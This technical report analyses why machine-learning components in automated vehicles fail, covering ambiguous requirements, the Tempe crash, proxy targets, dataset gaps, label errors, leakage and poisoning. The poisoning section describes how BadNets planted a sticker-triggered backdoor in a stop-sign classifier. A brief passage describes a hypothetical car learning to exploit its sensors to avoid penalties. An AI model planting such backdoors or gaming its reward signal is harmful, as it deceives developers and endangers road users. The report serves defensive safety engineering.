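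The remaining problems are that some metrics do not express the safety requirement and some requirements are ambiguous. For example, Hawkins's robustness requirement covers fog at the levels "none, low, med, high" but does not define them by visibility in metres. The testers measured haze on a numerical scale, and Hawkins gives no conversion between the two. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model that passes up to a haze level of 0.5 has passed for "high" fog.

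### Separating a specification fault from a data fault

Many specification faults first appear as gaps in the data, so investigators may blame the people who collected it. To check whether collection was at fault, investigators can ask whether the trained model would still make the error if the collectors had delivered every image the specification required, correctly labelled and in any quantity, but nothing beyond it.

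If a detector misses signs in heavy rain, and the collectors supplied too few images of heavy rain although the specification required them, the fault is in the data, because perfect data would have included enough of these images. If the same detector misses signs half covered in snow, and the specification doesn't mention snow, perfect data would not include snow either. The error would remain, which suggests a fault in the specification.

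An error that persists even with perfect data does not prove that the specification is at fault, because a network that is too small would also keep making errors. Investigators therefore need to check that a corrected specification, properly followed, would have prevented the error. It probably would have prevented the errors on snow-covered signs, but not those of the undersized network, because the specification was already correct in that case.

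Ambiguous requirements complicate the test because "perfect data" then has more than one meaning. For example, hazy images and images of dense fog both satisfy the request for "fog". If a detector trained on the hazy images misses signs that one trained on the dense-fog images would find, the ambiguity is the cause.

### Two readings of SR2

SR2, the requirement on false detections, is ambiguous because its 99% could be a confidence score or a share of frames. It could forbid false stop-sign detections with a confidence score above 0.99, or it could require that, of the frames without a stop sign, more than 99% produce no stop-sign detection.

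The rate reading is the likelier one, but a supplier could build to the confidence reading in good faith. Two invented detectors show how much depends on the choice:

| Detector | False signs | Their score | Confidence reading | Rate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 frame in 5 | 0.90 | Passes | Fails |
| B | 1 frame in 1,000 | 0.995 | Fails | Passes |

If the decision component acts on any box with a score above 0.5, detector A is the worse of the two, because at 10 frames a second it would report a false sign twice a second.

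Reading the requirement as a rate is more sensible but still loose. It allows errors in 1% of frames, which at 10 frames a second is one false sign every 10 seconds on average, or 360 an hour. The decision component could brake only after a sign is detected in three frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million, and at 36,000 frames an hour the car would brake for a false sign about once every 28 hours.

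But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. A board that the detector reports as a stop sign for ten seconds produces 100 false frames, so the 1% limit allows one such board in every 10,000 frames, or about every 17 minutes. Waiting for three frames gives no protection against this. A clearer requirement would state the score at which a box counts as a detection, the permitted share of false frames and the longest permitted run of them.

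More recent requirements have similar problems. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) derives example requirements under ISO/PAS 8800 for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The module must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation.

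Another of their requirements is that the module compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. One per cent of these is 1,800 errors, so the limit of one error is far stricter and makes the 99% threshold redundant. Alternatively, a continuous run of wrong outputs might count as a single false classification. A six-minute run, 1% of ten hours, would then satisfy both halves of the requirement, although the driver could have their hands off the wheel on an unsuitable road throughout. Abbaspour and colleagues offer their list as a proof of concept, so its wording is not final.

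### One score for three requirements

Hawkins's developers do not test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately. They replace all three with one machine-learning requirement, that the mean average precision in detecting a stop sign shall be at least 0.90. In its usual form, testers calculate this score as follows:

1. They compare each predicted box with the true one by dividing the area where the boxes overlap by the total area that they cover together. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and the ratio reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.
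2. They sort all detections by confidence, highest first, and work down the list. At each point they calculate the precision, which is the share of detections so far that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of all true signs found so far.
3. They plot precision $p$ against recall $r$ and take the area under the curve as the average precision: $AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$. It reaches 1 only if the detector finds every sign and ranks them all above its false detections.
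4. They average the result over the classes of object, and in some versions over several overlap thresholds as well.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames, each with one stop sign within 80 metres. A detector finds 920 of the signs, ranks them all above its false detections, and misses the other 80. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the curve ends, so its average precision is 0.92 and it passes. But it fails SR1, which requires detection in 95% of frames, because it detects the sign in only 92%.

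The example is not unusual. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall that a detector reaches, so a score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90% of the signs at some confidence level. Raising the required score to 0.95 would not be enough either, because the score covers every confidence level while the car uses one cut-off. A detector might find 980 of the 1,000 signs and score 0.98, but give 130 of them a confidence below 0.5. If the decision component ignores boxes below 0.5, it uses detections of only 850 signs.

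The mean can hide even more if developers average over all 43 classes in the dataset. Hawkins's requirement concerns stop signs, but a model that scored 0.30 on stop signs and 0.92 on each of the other 42 classes would still have a mean of 0.906.

The location requirement, SR3, has a different fault. It allows an error of 1.2 metres on the road, whereas the overlap ratio compares areas in the image. Suppose the system estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall still has an overlap ratio of 0.83, which most thresholds accept, but the system would place a sign 80 metres away about seven metres too close.

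Hawkins acknowledges that a composite score needs justification, and asks developers to show that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. For SR3, he asks them to show that an overlap ratio that violates the score also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any box that violates SR3 also fails on overlap. The oversized box shows that this may not hold. What Hawkins asks developers to show may also be false, since a correctly sized box 30 centimetres to one side of a sign 75 centimetres wide has an overlap ratio of only 0.43 but is well within the 1.2-metre limit.

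With a poor metric, developers can accept a detector that misses signs, although the metric does not cause the misses. In the use case, the metric also influences which model the car gets, because the developers choose among many candidates by their scores. They could keep using mean average precision to compare candidates and check the chosen one directly against SR1, SR2 and SR3. They would need that check even with a metric that weighted errors by how dangerous they are.

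### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the system's data. The system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

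Uber's system sorted detected objects into vehicles, bicyclists, pedestrians and "other", and used the class to predict where each would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed and direction as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system made a new prediction without using the object's earlier positions.

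The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
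| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. A rough calculation suggests that the car could otherwise have stopped in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

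According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had reason to expect such pedestrians. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its vehicle operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions. Uber also trained the operators for such encounters.

The crash belongs first under specification because the system was not required to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Even perfect data collected for that specification could leave out a woman walking a bicycle across a dark road. A requirement to handle such crossings would have given the developers a reason to collect examples, keep an object's history when its class changed, and test the result.

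The classifier may also have been at fault. Had the system recognised her as a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted her path from her movement despite the omission. The NTSB does not trace the misclassifications to the training data or the model, so either may be a second root cause. But misclassifications are to be expected in a system under development, and the design was still at fault because it made the system lose her movement history with each one.

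The NTSB gives the probable cause of the collision as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. It does not use the term "specification fault". The NTSB's finding explains why nobody prevented the collision, whereas "root cause" in this report means the reason the system's outputs were wrong.

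According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the system after the crash so that it kept using an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and no longer delayed its response in an emergency. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. This is Uber's own result, and it does not show which change made the difference, because the revised software also contained other changes.

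### Targets that stand in for something else

In Tempe, the design left out a situation. A specification can also cover every situation but set the wrong quantity as the target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

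Cost understated how ill Black patients were, although it seems a reasonable stand-in for illness because sick people need more treatment. Black patients in the United States had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

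Even perfect cost data would contain the same difference in spending, so a model trained on it would reproduce the error. Choosing a target closer to health itself would help, but more records or more careful bookkeeping would not.

Systems that learn by trial and error can exploit such a gap. Salay and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that receives a penalty when its sensors show it driving too close to other vehicles. The developers wanted the car to keep a safe distance, but the penalty depends on the distance the sensors measure. The car could therefore learn to exploit weaknesses in the sensors so that they no longer register how close it is.

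Abbaspour and colleagues' 2026 requirements make a less obvious substitution, using a module's confidence that the car is inside its operational design domain in place of whether it actually is. A confidence score below 0.80 triggers an alert to the driver and a controlled slowdown. The hazard they analyse is that the system wrongly locates the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. If the module makes this error with high confidence, the score stays above 0.80 and there is no alert or slowdown. They suggest raising the threshold to 0.85 if the measured risk is too high, but this helps only if wrong answers tend to have low scores. Their requirement to combine satellite positioning, camera and radar is a better safeguard, because it can reveal a high-confidence error from a single source.

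### Models that the specification cannot tell apart

Even with the right target, a specification may fail to single out a model that behaves well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing one.

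Models that score equally on an ordinary accuracy test can behave very differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that the accuracy test does not cover. Models with equivalent accuracy test scores gave different stress test results in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

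Variation between seeds distinguishes underspecification from a mismatch between training and use. With underspecification, one seed may produce a model that relies on a misleading feature while another produces a model that does not. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that performed as well as possible on those images would have to use the marks, and retraining with another seed would not help.

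D'Amour and colleagues use "specification" for the model, the data and the accuracy test together, which is wider than a written list of requirements. The problem could therefore be classified under model building, where the arbitrary choices occur. But developers cannot deliberately choose the better model unless they know what to look for. If the requirements mention only average accuracy, they are the earliest thing the developers could have changed. Even perfect data that met the same requirements would not determine which model to choose if several models could fit it equally well.

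This could happen in Hawkins's 2025 use case, where the developers choose among many candidates by their balance of missed and false detections. Two candidates with the same balance could differ on signs with stickers or snow on them, and the selection would not show the difference. The robustness requirement reduces the problem because the developers must test each candidate in rain, fog and the other listed conditions.

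The 2026 requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues go further in the same direction. Accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between dry and wet roads, which corresponds to what D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. Accuracy must also fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres, the camera image is moderately noisy or the weather is light to moderate. This is close to a "shifted" evaluation, in which the test data differ from the training data in a known way. Abbaspour and colleagues do not report testing a trained model against these limits. Such requirements can reveal differences between models only under the conditions they name, so they would miss a difference between two detectors that appears only in snow.

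## Faults in the training data

A dataset insufficiency is a property of the training or test data that can lead to errors, such as a missing weather condition or a batch of wrong labels. It often concerns the dataset as a whole. For example, checking a set of 52,000 stop-sign photographs one by one would not reveal that none shows snow.

The training and test data often share an insufficiency because developers usually draw both sets from the same collection.

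### The stop-sign dataset

Hawkins turns the detector's performance and robustness requirements into five data requirements, then describes how the developers checked their German images against them.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Images representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
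| DR2 | Only road signs found in the UK | Removed images of signs that do not apply there |
| DR3 | Boxes that contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK's 2016 regulations | Merged the wildlife warning signs into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
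| DR5 | Samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions | Added synthetic images because heavy rain was scarce |

Each of these choices saves time or money, and each risks a particular insufficiency.

### Missing and rare conditions

A training algorithm usually minimises an average loss, where the loss for one image measures how far the model's output is from the label. If 2% of the training images show heavy rain, the average is:

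$$L = 0.98\,L_{\text{other}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{rain}}$$

The algorithm will make a change that lowers the loss on the other images by one unit even if it raises the loss in heavy rain by almost 49. The trade-off is seldom this large, because much of what helps a detector on dry days also helps it in rain, but minimising the average loss does not prevent it. If the training set contains no heavy rain, performance in that condition has no effect on the average loss, and the detector's behaviour there depends on how well it generalises from other weather.

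An average can hide the same gap during testing. Suppose that 2% of the frames with a stop sign within 80 metres are in heavy rain, and that the detector finds the sign in 40% of these and in 96.5% of the rest:

$$0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.965 = 0.954$$

The detector meets the 95% required by SR1, yet it misses the sign in 60% of the heavy-rain frames. It could miss every sign in a condition that made up 1.5% of the frames and still meet SR1, since $0.985 \times 0.965$ is just over 0.95. The misses would also occur close together, because a car approaching a junction in a cloudburst has heavy rain in every frame.

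A condition missing from the training data can show up as a cluster of errors in one kind of weather, light or place. To detect it, and to meet Hawkins's robustness requirement, testers need a separate score for each condition. They also need enough images to make each score meaningful. A fifth of 52,000 images is about 10,400, or roughly 240 per class if the classes are equal. If 2% of these show heavy rain, the testers have about five stop signs in heavy rain. A detector that finds only 85% of signs in those conditions would find all five 44% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, testers would need 59 independent images, not frames of the same sign, without a miss, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05.

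Conditions also occur together, so DR5 requires combinations of them. Hawkins's list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations. A balanced set of 52,000 images has about 1,200 stop signs, so it cannot include a stop sign for every combination unless many of the combinations are not viable.

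A less demanding target is to cover every pair of levels, such as high rain with darkness. There are 183 pairs, and 1,200 well-distributed images could show each at least 75 times. But any particular combination of three conditions could still be missing. Hawkins's verification team added images of obscured signs in fog and low light because such scenes had been particularly difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems.

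#### Filling a gap with synthetic images

The developers used generative AI to add rain and glare to images, and simple mathematical models to add fog. Synthetic images let developers produce rare or dangerous scenes in large numbers. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists synthetic data as one of the three usual sources for driving datasets, along with physically collected and augmented data.

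Generated images can add heavy-rain examples to the training data but may not teach the detector much about heavy rain. In a real downpour, drops also land on the lens, other cars throw up spray and the wet road reflects their lights. If the generator only draws streaks across a dry street, the detector learns to cope only with streaks. The developers check a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy, which should catch the worst ones.

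The test set can have the same weakness. If its rainy images come from the same generator, a good score shows only that the detector works in the rain that generator produces. Even a few dozen real heavy-rain images, used only for testing, would give better evidence.

### Unrepresentative sampling

A dataset can include every condition and still be sampled from the wrong population. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the part of the 5259 series on data quality measures, uses the term "target population" for the population a project wants to draw conclusions about. For the stop-sign detector, this is the set of frames that the vehicle's own camera will record on British roads, but the developers sampled German roads with a different camera.

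Stop signs look much the same in Germany and Britain, but their surroundings differ. British traffic drives on the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image, and British streets contain different shopfronts, posts and vehicles that the detector might mistake for a sign. Removing the images of German-only signs satisfies DR2, which restricts what the dataset may contain, but the dataset still lacks British signs and streets.

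The developers' check of DR1 has a similar weakness. Hawkins explains that representative images should reflect both the type of camera and its position on the vehicle, but the check he describes covers performance and resolution and does not mention position. A camera on a truck's cab captures signs from a different height than one behind a car's windscreen, and checking the resolution would not reveal this difference.

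#### Balance against representativeness

DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign so that the training data includes enough of the rare ones. A balanced set cannot also reflect how often each sign occurs on the road, and the difference affects the model's confidence. Suppose that stop signs are 1 in 43 of the training signs but 1 in 200 of those on the road, and that a particular blurred image is 100 times more likely to come from a stop sign than from any other sign. The odds that it shows a stop sign are 100 to 42 (70%) with the training frequencies, but 100 to 199 (33%) with the road frequencies. A detector that has learned the training frequencies will report too many stop signs when it is unsure, which makes SR2, the limit on false detections, harder to meet. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data in the same way as the development data.

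Merging the wildlife signs makes the class sizes equal without adding any images. If the collection has 1,000 deer signs and 20 toad signs, the merged class still has only 20 toad signs, but a table of class sizes no longer shows the shortage. The merged set also fails DR4 as written, because the UK regulations define each sign separately. This matters little if the car responds to every wildlife sign by slowing down, and it has no direct effect on stop signs.

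Leaving out speed-limit signs could do more harm to the stop-sign detector. Some of the discarded images may show heavy rain, and even a speed-limit sign in the rain helps the network learn what rain does to an image. The developers should compare conditions in the images they keep with those in the images they discard.

An unrepresentative sample typically produces good test scores but worse results from the first day in service, whereas a change in the world after training affects results later. The most direct way to detect an unrepresentative sample is to drive the target vehicle in Britain, label a modest number of its frames, and compare the detector's scores on those frames and on the German test images.

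### Wrong and inconsistent labels

If labellers randomly mistake a stop sign for another sign once in a hundred times, the 99 correct labels largely outweigh the wrong one, although a large network can also memorise individual mistakes. Systematic mistakes do more damage. If every labeller boxes only the visible part of a half-hidden sign, the detector will learn to do the same. If half of them draw the full outline instead, it may predict a box somewhere in between. Hawkins warns that labelling errors become more likely as the team grows and practices diverge.

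DR3 is meant to settle this question, but it limits the error in only one direction. A box twice as wide as the sign still satisfies DR3 because it contains the whole sign. A detector trained on such boxes may report signs as closer than they are, which would violate SR3, the requirement on position. DR3 should also state how much background a box may include.

#### How common label errors are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports an audit of the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. The researchers used an algorithm to flag labels that a trained model confidently contradicted, then asked crowd workers to judge the flagged items. On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the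 ten datasets and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are lower bounds because the workers checked only the flagged items.

The audit covered general research benchmarks, so its percentages do not transfer to a safety-related dataset with trained labellers. It shows that a test set can be in use for years without anyone correcting its labels. It also shows that label errors can affect which model a developer chooses, because a smaller network overtook a larger one on corrected labels after a modest rise in the share of originally mislabelled images.

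#### Errors in the test labels

Some label errors make a detector look worse than it is. If 30 of 1,000 frames labelled "stop sign" actually show another sign, a perfect detector will score 97%. The testers will probably look at the 30 apparent misses and find the mistake.

Overlooked signs are more dangerous. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 80 of 1,000 test frames and so fails SR1. In 40 of those 80 frames, the image is so dark or hazy that the labellers overlooked the sign too. These frames have no label for the sign, so the testers do not count them as misses. They find 40 misses in the other 960 frames, calculate a detection rate of 95.8% and pass the detector.

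Automated labelling can make this worse. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues report that SAM2, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, can cut manual annotation work by 33 to 36% with nearly the same accuracy. They also report that labelling models make unpredictable errors and that human review is slow. A labelling model and a detector may both miss signs in the same dark frames, so when neither finds a sign, that is only weak evidence that the frame contains none.

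#### Finding wrong labels

Random sampling, which the developers used for DR3, estimates the overall error rate well but is poor at finding concentrated errors. Suppose heavily obscured signs make up 2% of the images and 30% of their boxes are wrong. A sample of 500 boxes will include about ten obscured signs, about three of them with wrong boxes. The overall error rate of 0.6% looks excellent, although 30% of the labels are wrong for the signs where the detector most needs good examples.

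Reviewers can find more labelling errors by sampling heavily from difficult conditions, or by having two people label the same images independently. They can also look first at labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions, as Northcutt and colleagues did. If the wrong labels mostly come from one labeller or one week, the cause is probably in the labellers' instructions or training.

### Features that predict the label by accident

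A model learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training set, whether or not the connection holds elsewhere. The ink marks around suspicious skin lesions were one example. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined another, in models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These models were trained on collections in which the positive and negative images came largely from different sources. Hospitals differ in their equipment, how they position patients and the letters they print on images, so a model could do well by recognising the source and ignoring the lungs.

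DeGrave and colleagues tested the models on held-out images from the same sources as the training data and on images from other hospitals. The models appeared accurate on the held-out images but did much worse on those from other hospitals. Methods for finding which parts of an image influenced the result pointed to features outside the lungs, including text markers near the image's edge. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at another hospital is still not a complete safeguard, because the same accidental feature may occur there too.

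Collecting more images from the same sources would not have helped, because the accidental feature would have been just as useful. The developers would have needed positive and negative images from each hospital.

The synthetic rain creates a similar risk for the stop-sign detector. Suppose the developers add generated rain mostly to stop-sign images, because the safety requirements concern stop signs. Image generators can leave a texture too faint for people to notice, so reviewers would not find it by looking at the images. The detector could learn to associate this texture with stop signs, and then score well on synthetic rain but miss signs in real rain. Developers can avoid this by adding the same generated rain to every class of sign and to scenes without signs.

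Differences in file compression can have the same effect. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues recommend that developers compress the training, validation and test sets in the same way. Compression should also be consistent across classes. If the stop-sign images came from an archive with stronger compression, the compression would help predict the label.

The usual warning that a detector relies on background features is a near-perfect score on held-out data followed by a sharp drop on data from another source. Testers can then edit the images to find the feature. If they paint out a stop sign and the detector still reports one, it is relying on something in the background. This reliance is not always a defect, because a white line across the road does make a stop sign more likely. But a detector that depends on the line will miss signs at junctions where the line has worn away.

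### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when the training and test sets share information that would not be available in use. The model can then score well by memorising training data. Leakage inflates the test score and can lead developers to select a model that memorises well, but it does not itself make the detector miss a sign.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give two common examples: splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets, and taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather and traffic. The first is a risk for the stop-sign dataset, because Hawkins does not specify how the developers chose the fifth of the images set aside for internal testing. If the camera recorded 30 frames of each sign and the developers chose at random, an average of six would go into the test set and 24 into the training set. The training set would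 then include nearly every sign in the test set, with the same street behind it.

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied models that draw a map of the road from live sensor data. They measured how overlap between training and evaluation locations affected results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets. More than 80% of the nuScenes validation and test samples, and 40% of those in Argoverse 2, lay within five metres of a training sample. When Lilja and colleagues split the data so that training and test locations did not overlap, some models lost more than 45 points of mean average precision on a scale of 100. Some earlier conclusions about which design worked best also no longer held.

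Memorising a street helps a stop-sign detector less than it helps a model that has to draw the street, so the detector's score would probably fall by less. The size of the drawing model's drop still shows how misleading a leaky test set can be.

Developers can search for leakage by comparing images in the training and test sets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe a method, tested on the driving datasets KITTI and Cirrus, that computes a short fingerprint for each image. Similar images have similar fingerprints, so a close match between the sets indicates possible leakage. The method works well for consecutive frames, but it may overlook two pictures of the same junction taken from different directions. Assigning all images of a street or town to the same set prevents both kinds of leakage.

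Image augmentation can leak development data into the verification set even after a careful split. Hawkins's verification team altered existing images to create conditions that it could not photograph. If any of the original images came from the development data, the verification set contains streets already used in development, with haze added, even though the people who assembled the set were independent of the developers.

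### Deliberate poisoning

Data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) lists bias, poisoning and omission as problems that can affect even carefully curated training data. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or changes training data to make the model misbehave. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy or make it fail only when a chosen trigger is present.

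In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the second type of attack on a stop-sign classifier. They added mislabelled training images of signs with a small sticker. The classifier then worked normally on ordinary signs but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The hidden behaviour could also persist after the network was retrained for another task, which matters to developers who reuse a network, as Hawkins's developers did.

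Ordinary testing does not reveal such an attack because the test images contain no stickers, so the score stays high. A label check may not reveal it either. If an attacker added 100 poisoned images to 52,000, a random sample of 500 would include about one, which a reviewer would probably take for a labelling mistake.

Developers therefore depend mainly on controlling where the data comes from. They can record the source of every image and label, restrict who may change them and use checksums to detect later alterations. They can also check whether wrongly labelled images share a visual feature, instead of just correcting each label. If poisoned data reaches the model, the attacker is to blame. But if a reasonable check would have stopped it, the engineering root cause is the developers' process for accepting data.

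### The dataset safety analysis in clause 11

ISO's table of contents gives dataset safety analysis about six of the sixteen pages in clause 11, which covers data. According to Hawkins's summary, the analysis must identify possible dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate the AI safety requirements. Developers then write dataset requirements that address the insufficiencies and specify countermeasures.

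An analyst would first count the stop-sign images taken in heavy rain and find too few. The root cause might be that the collection drivers returned to base whenever it rained hard. The calculation for SR1 shows that the overall detection rate could hide poor detection in heavy rain, so the detector needs a separate limit for those conditions. The dataset requirement might call for real images of at least 59 different stop signs in heavy rain for the test set, and several times as many for training. It would also require drivers to keep collecting images when it rains, as long as they can do so safely.

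Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) describe a two-way link between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. Developers can trace a later change in the heavy-rain limit to the images it affects, and trace a batch of bad images to the safety requirements it puts in doubt.

The 2025 paper by Abbaspour and colleagues places the analysis at three stages of dataset development. At the requirements stage, it can reveal that the requirements omit snow. At the design stage, it can catch a plan to split video frames at random, and during implementation it can catch labellers using different conventions. Analysts can work backwards from a hazard with a fault tree or forwards from a data defect with a failure mode and effects analysis. They can also use guide words to look for deviations.

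#### The properties that the analysis uses

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. For each property, analysts ask how the dataset might fall short.

ISO/IEC's document on data quality measures has 23 characteristics. It serves all kinds of data analysis, so some of them, such as portability, have little to do with whether a detector misses a sign. It is more useful for turning a general property into something measurable, because it treats balance, diversity and consistency as separate characteristics. Matching both lists to the kinds of insufficiency gives roughly this:

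| Insufficiency | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or rare conditions | Completeness | Completeness, diversity |
| Unrepresentative sampling | Representativeness | Representativeness, relevance, balance |
| Wrong or inconsistent labels | Accuracy, correctness | Accuracy, consistency |
| Accidental features | No direct match | No direct match |
| Leakage | Independence | No direct match, though similarity is close |
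| Poisoning | Integrity, traceability | Credibility, traceability |

Accidental features are the hardest to classify. Even when a set of chest X-rays has accurate labels and covers every stage of a disease, the letters printed on the images may predict the diagnosis. Abbaspour and colleagues allow developers to add properties for a particular application. A useful one would be that no class may come mainly from a single source.

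#### What a passed check proves

Checking a dataset against its requirements does not show whether the requirements are adequate. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' examples, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, so the check detects the 1,500 images that were not annotated. However, a set of 10,000 annotated images would pass even if they all showed the same street in sunny weather.

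Another example is a requirement that annotated pedestrians be no more than 70% hidden. The tests confirm that the software accepts a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden and rejects one who is 70.1% hidden. However, a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would also satisfy this limit, and a child who is 75% hidden behind a parked car falls outside it. To correct this insufficiency, the requirement would need to set a minimum number of pedestrians in each range of visibility.

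Clause 11 also requires a dataset lifecycle that accounts for insufficiencies observed after deployment. Many companies already collect images on which their models went wrong, correct the labels and retrain. This works only for errors that are detected. If a car drives past a stop sign that its detector missed, the error will go unrecorded unless it is identified using a map, another sensor or a person's observation.

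Judging whether an insufficiency could violate a safety requirement is the least settled part of the analysis. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude from their survey that it is still unclear how data bias, shifts in the data and poor data quality specifically affect safety. No general formula predicts how many signs a detector will miss because of a shortage of 500 rainy images. Developers can measure the effect for their own detector by training it with and without the additional rainy images, repeating each run with several random seeds, and comparing how many real signs it misses in heavy rain.

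## Faults in model design, training and tools

Developers can build a poor detector even from a sound specification and good data. A mistake in their choice of network, loss function or training settings, or in the code that prepares the images, can make the finished model worse. So can a bug in the software libraries they use or a defective chip in the computers they train on.

### What can go wrong

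A network's architecture is the arrangement of layers that turns an image into an output, and a bad choice of architecture can make the correct output impossible. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted zero whenever the correct answer was negative. Its last layer used ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so more training could not have helped. Suppose a stop-sign detector used ReLU to output a sign's sideways position, with negative numbers for the left. It would place every sign on the left directly ahead of the car.

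A loss function can favour greater confidence on easy cases over detecting rare objects. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 positions in a frame and one contains a sign. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is 99% at each empty position, these positions together contribute about 100 to the loss. Raising it to 99.9% would remove about 90. If the model gives the sign a probability of 1%, detecting it would reduce the loss by at most 4.6. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by raising the probabilities at empty positions than by detecting the sign. Developers can correct this by giving positions with signs more weight in the loss.

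Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. If the learning rate is too high, the algorithm keeps overshooting good values, and if it is too low, training ends before the weights get close to them. A developer interviewed for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) had seen accuracy change by up to 10 to 15% when the learning rate changed by a factor of 10 or 100.

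Performance also depends on how long the network trains. A network trained too briefly has not learned all it could from the images, but too much training may lead it to memorise them and do worse on new ones. Developers usually track the score on a separate validation set and keep the weights that scored highest.

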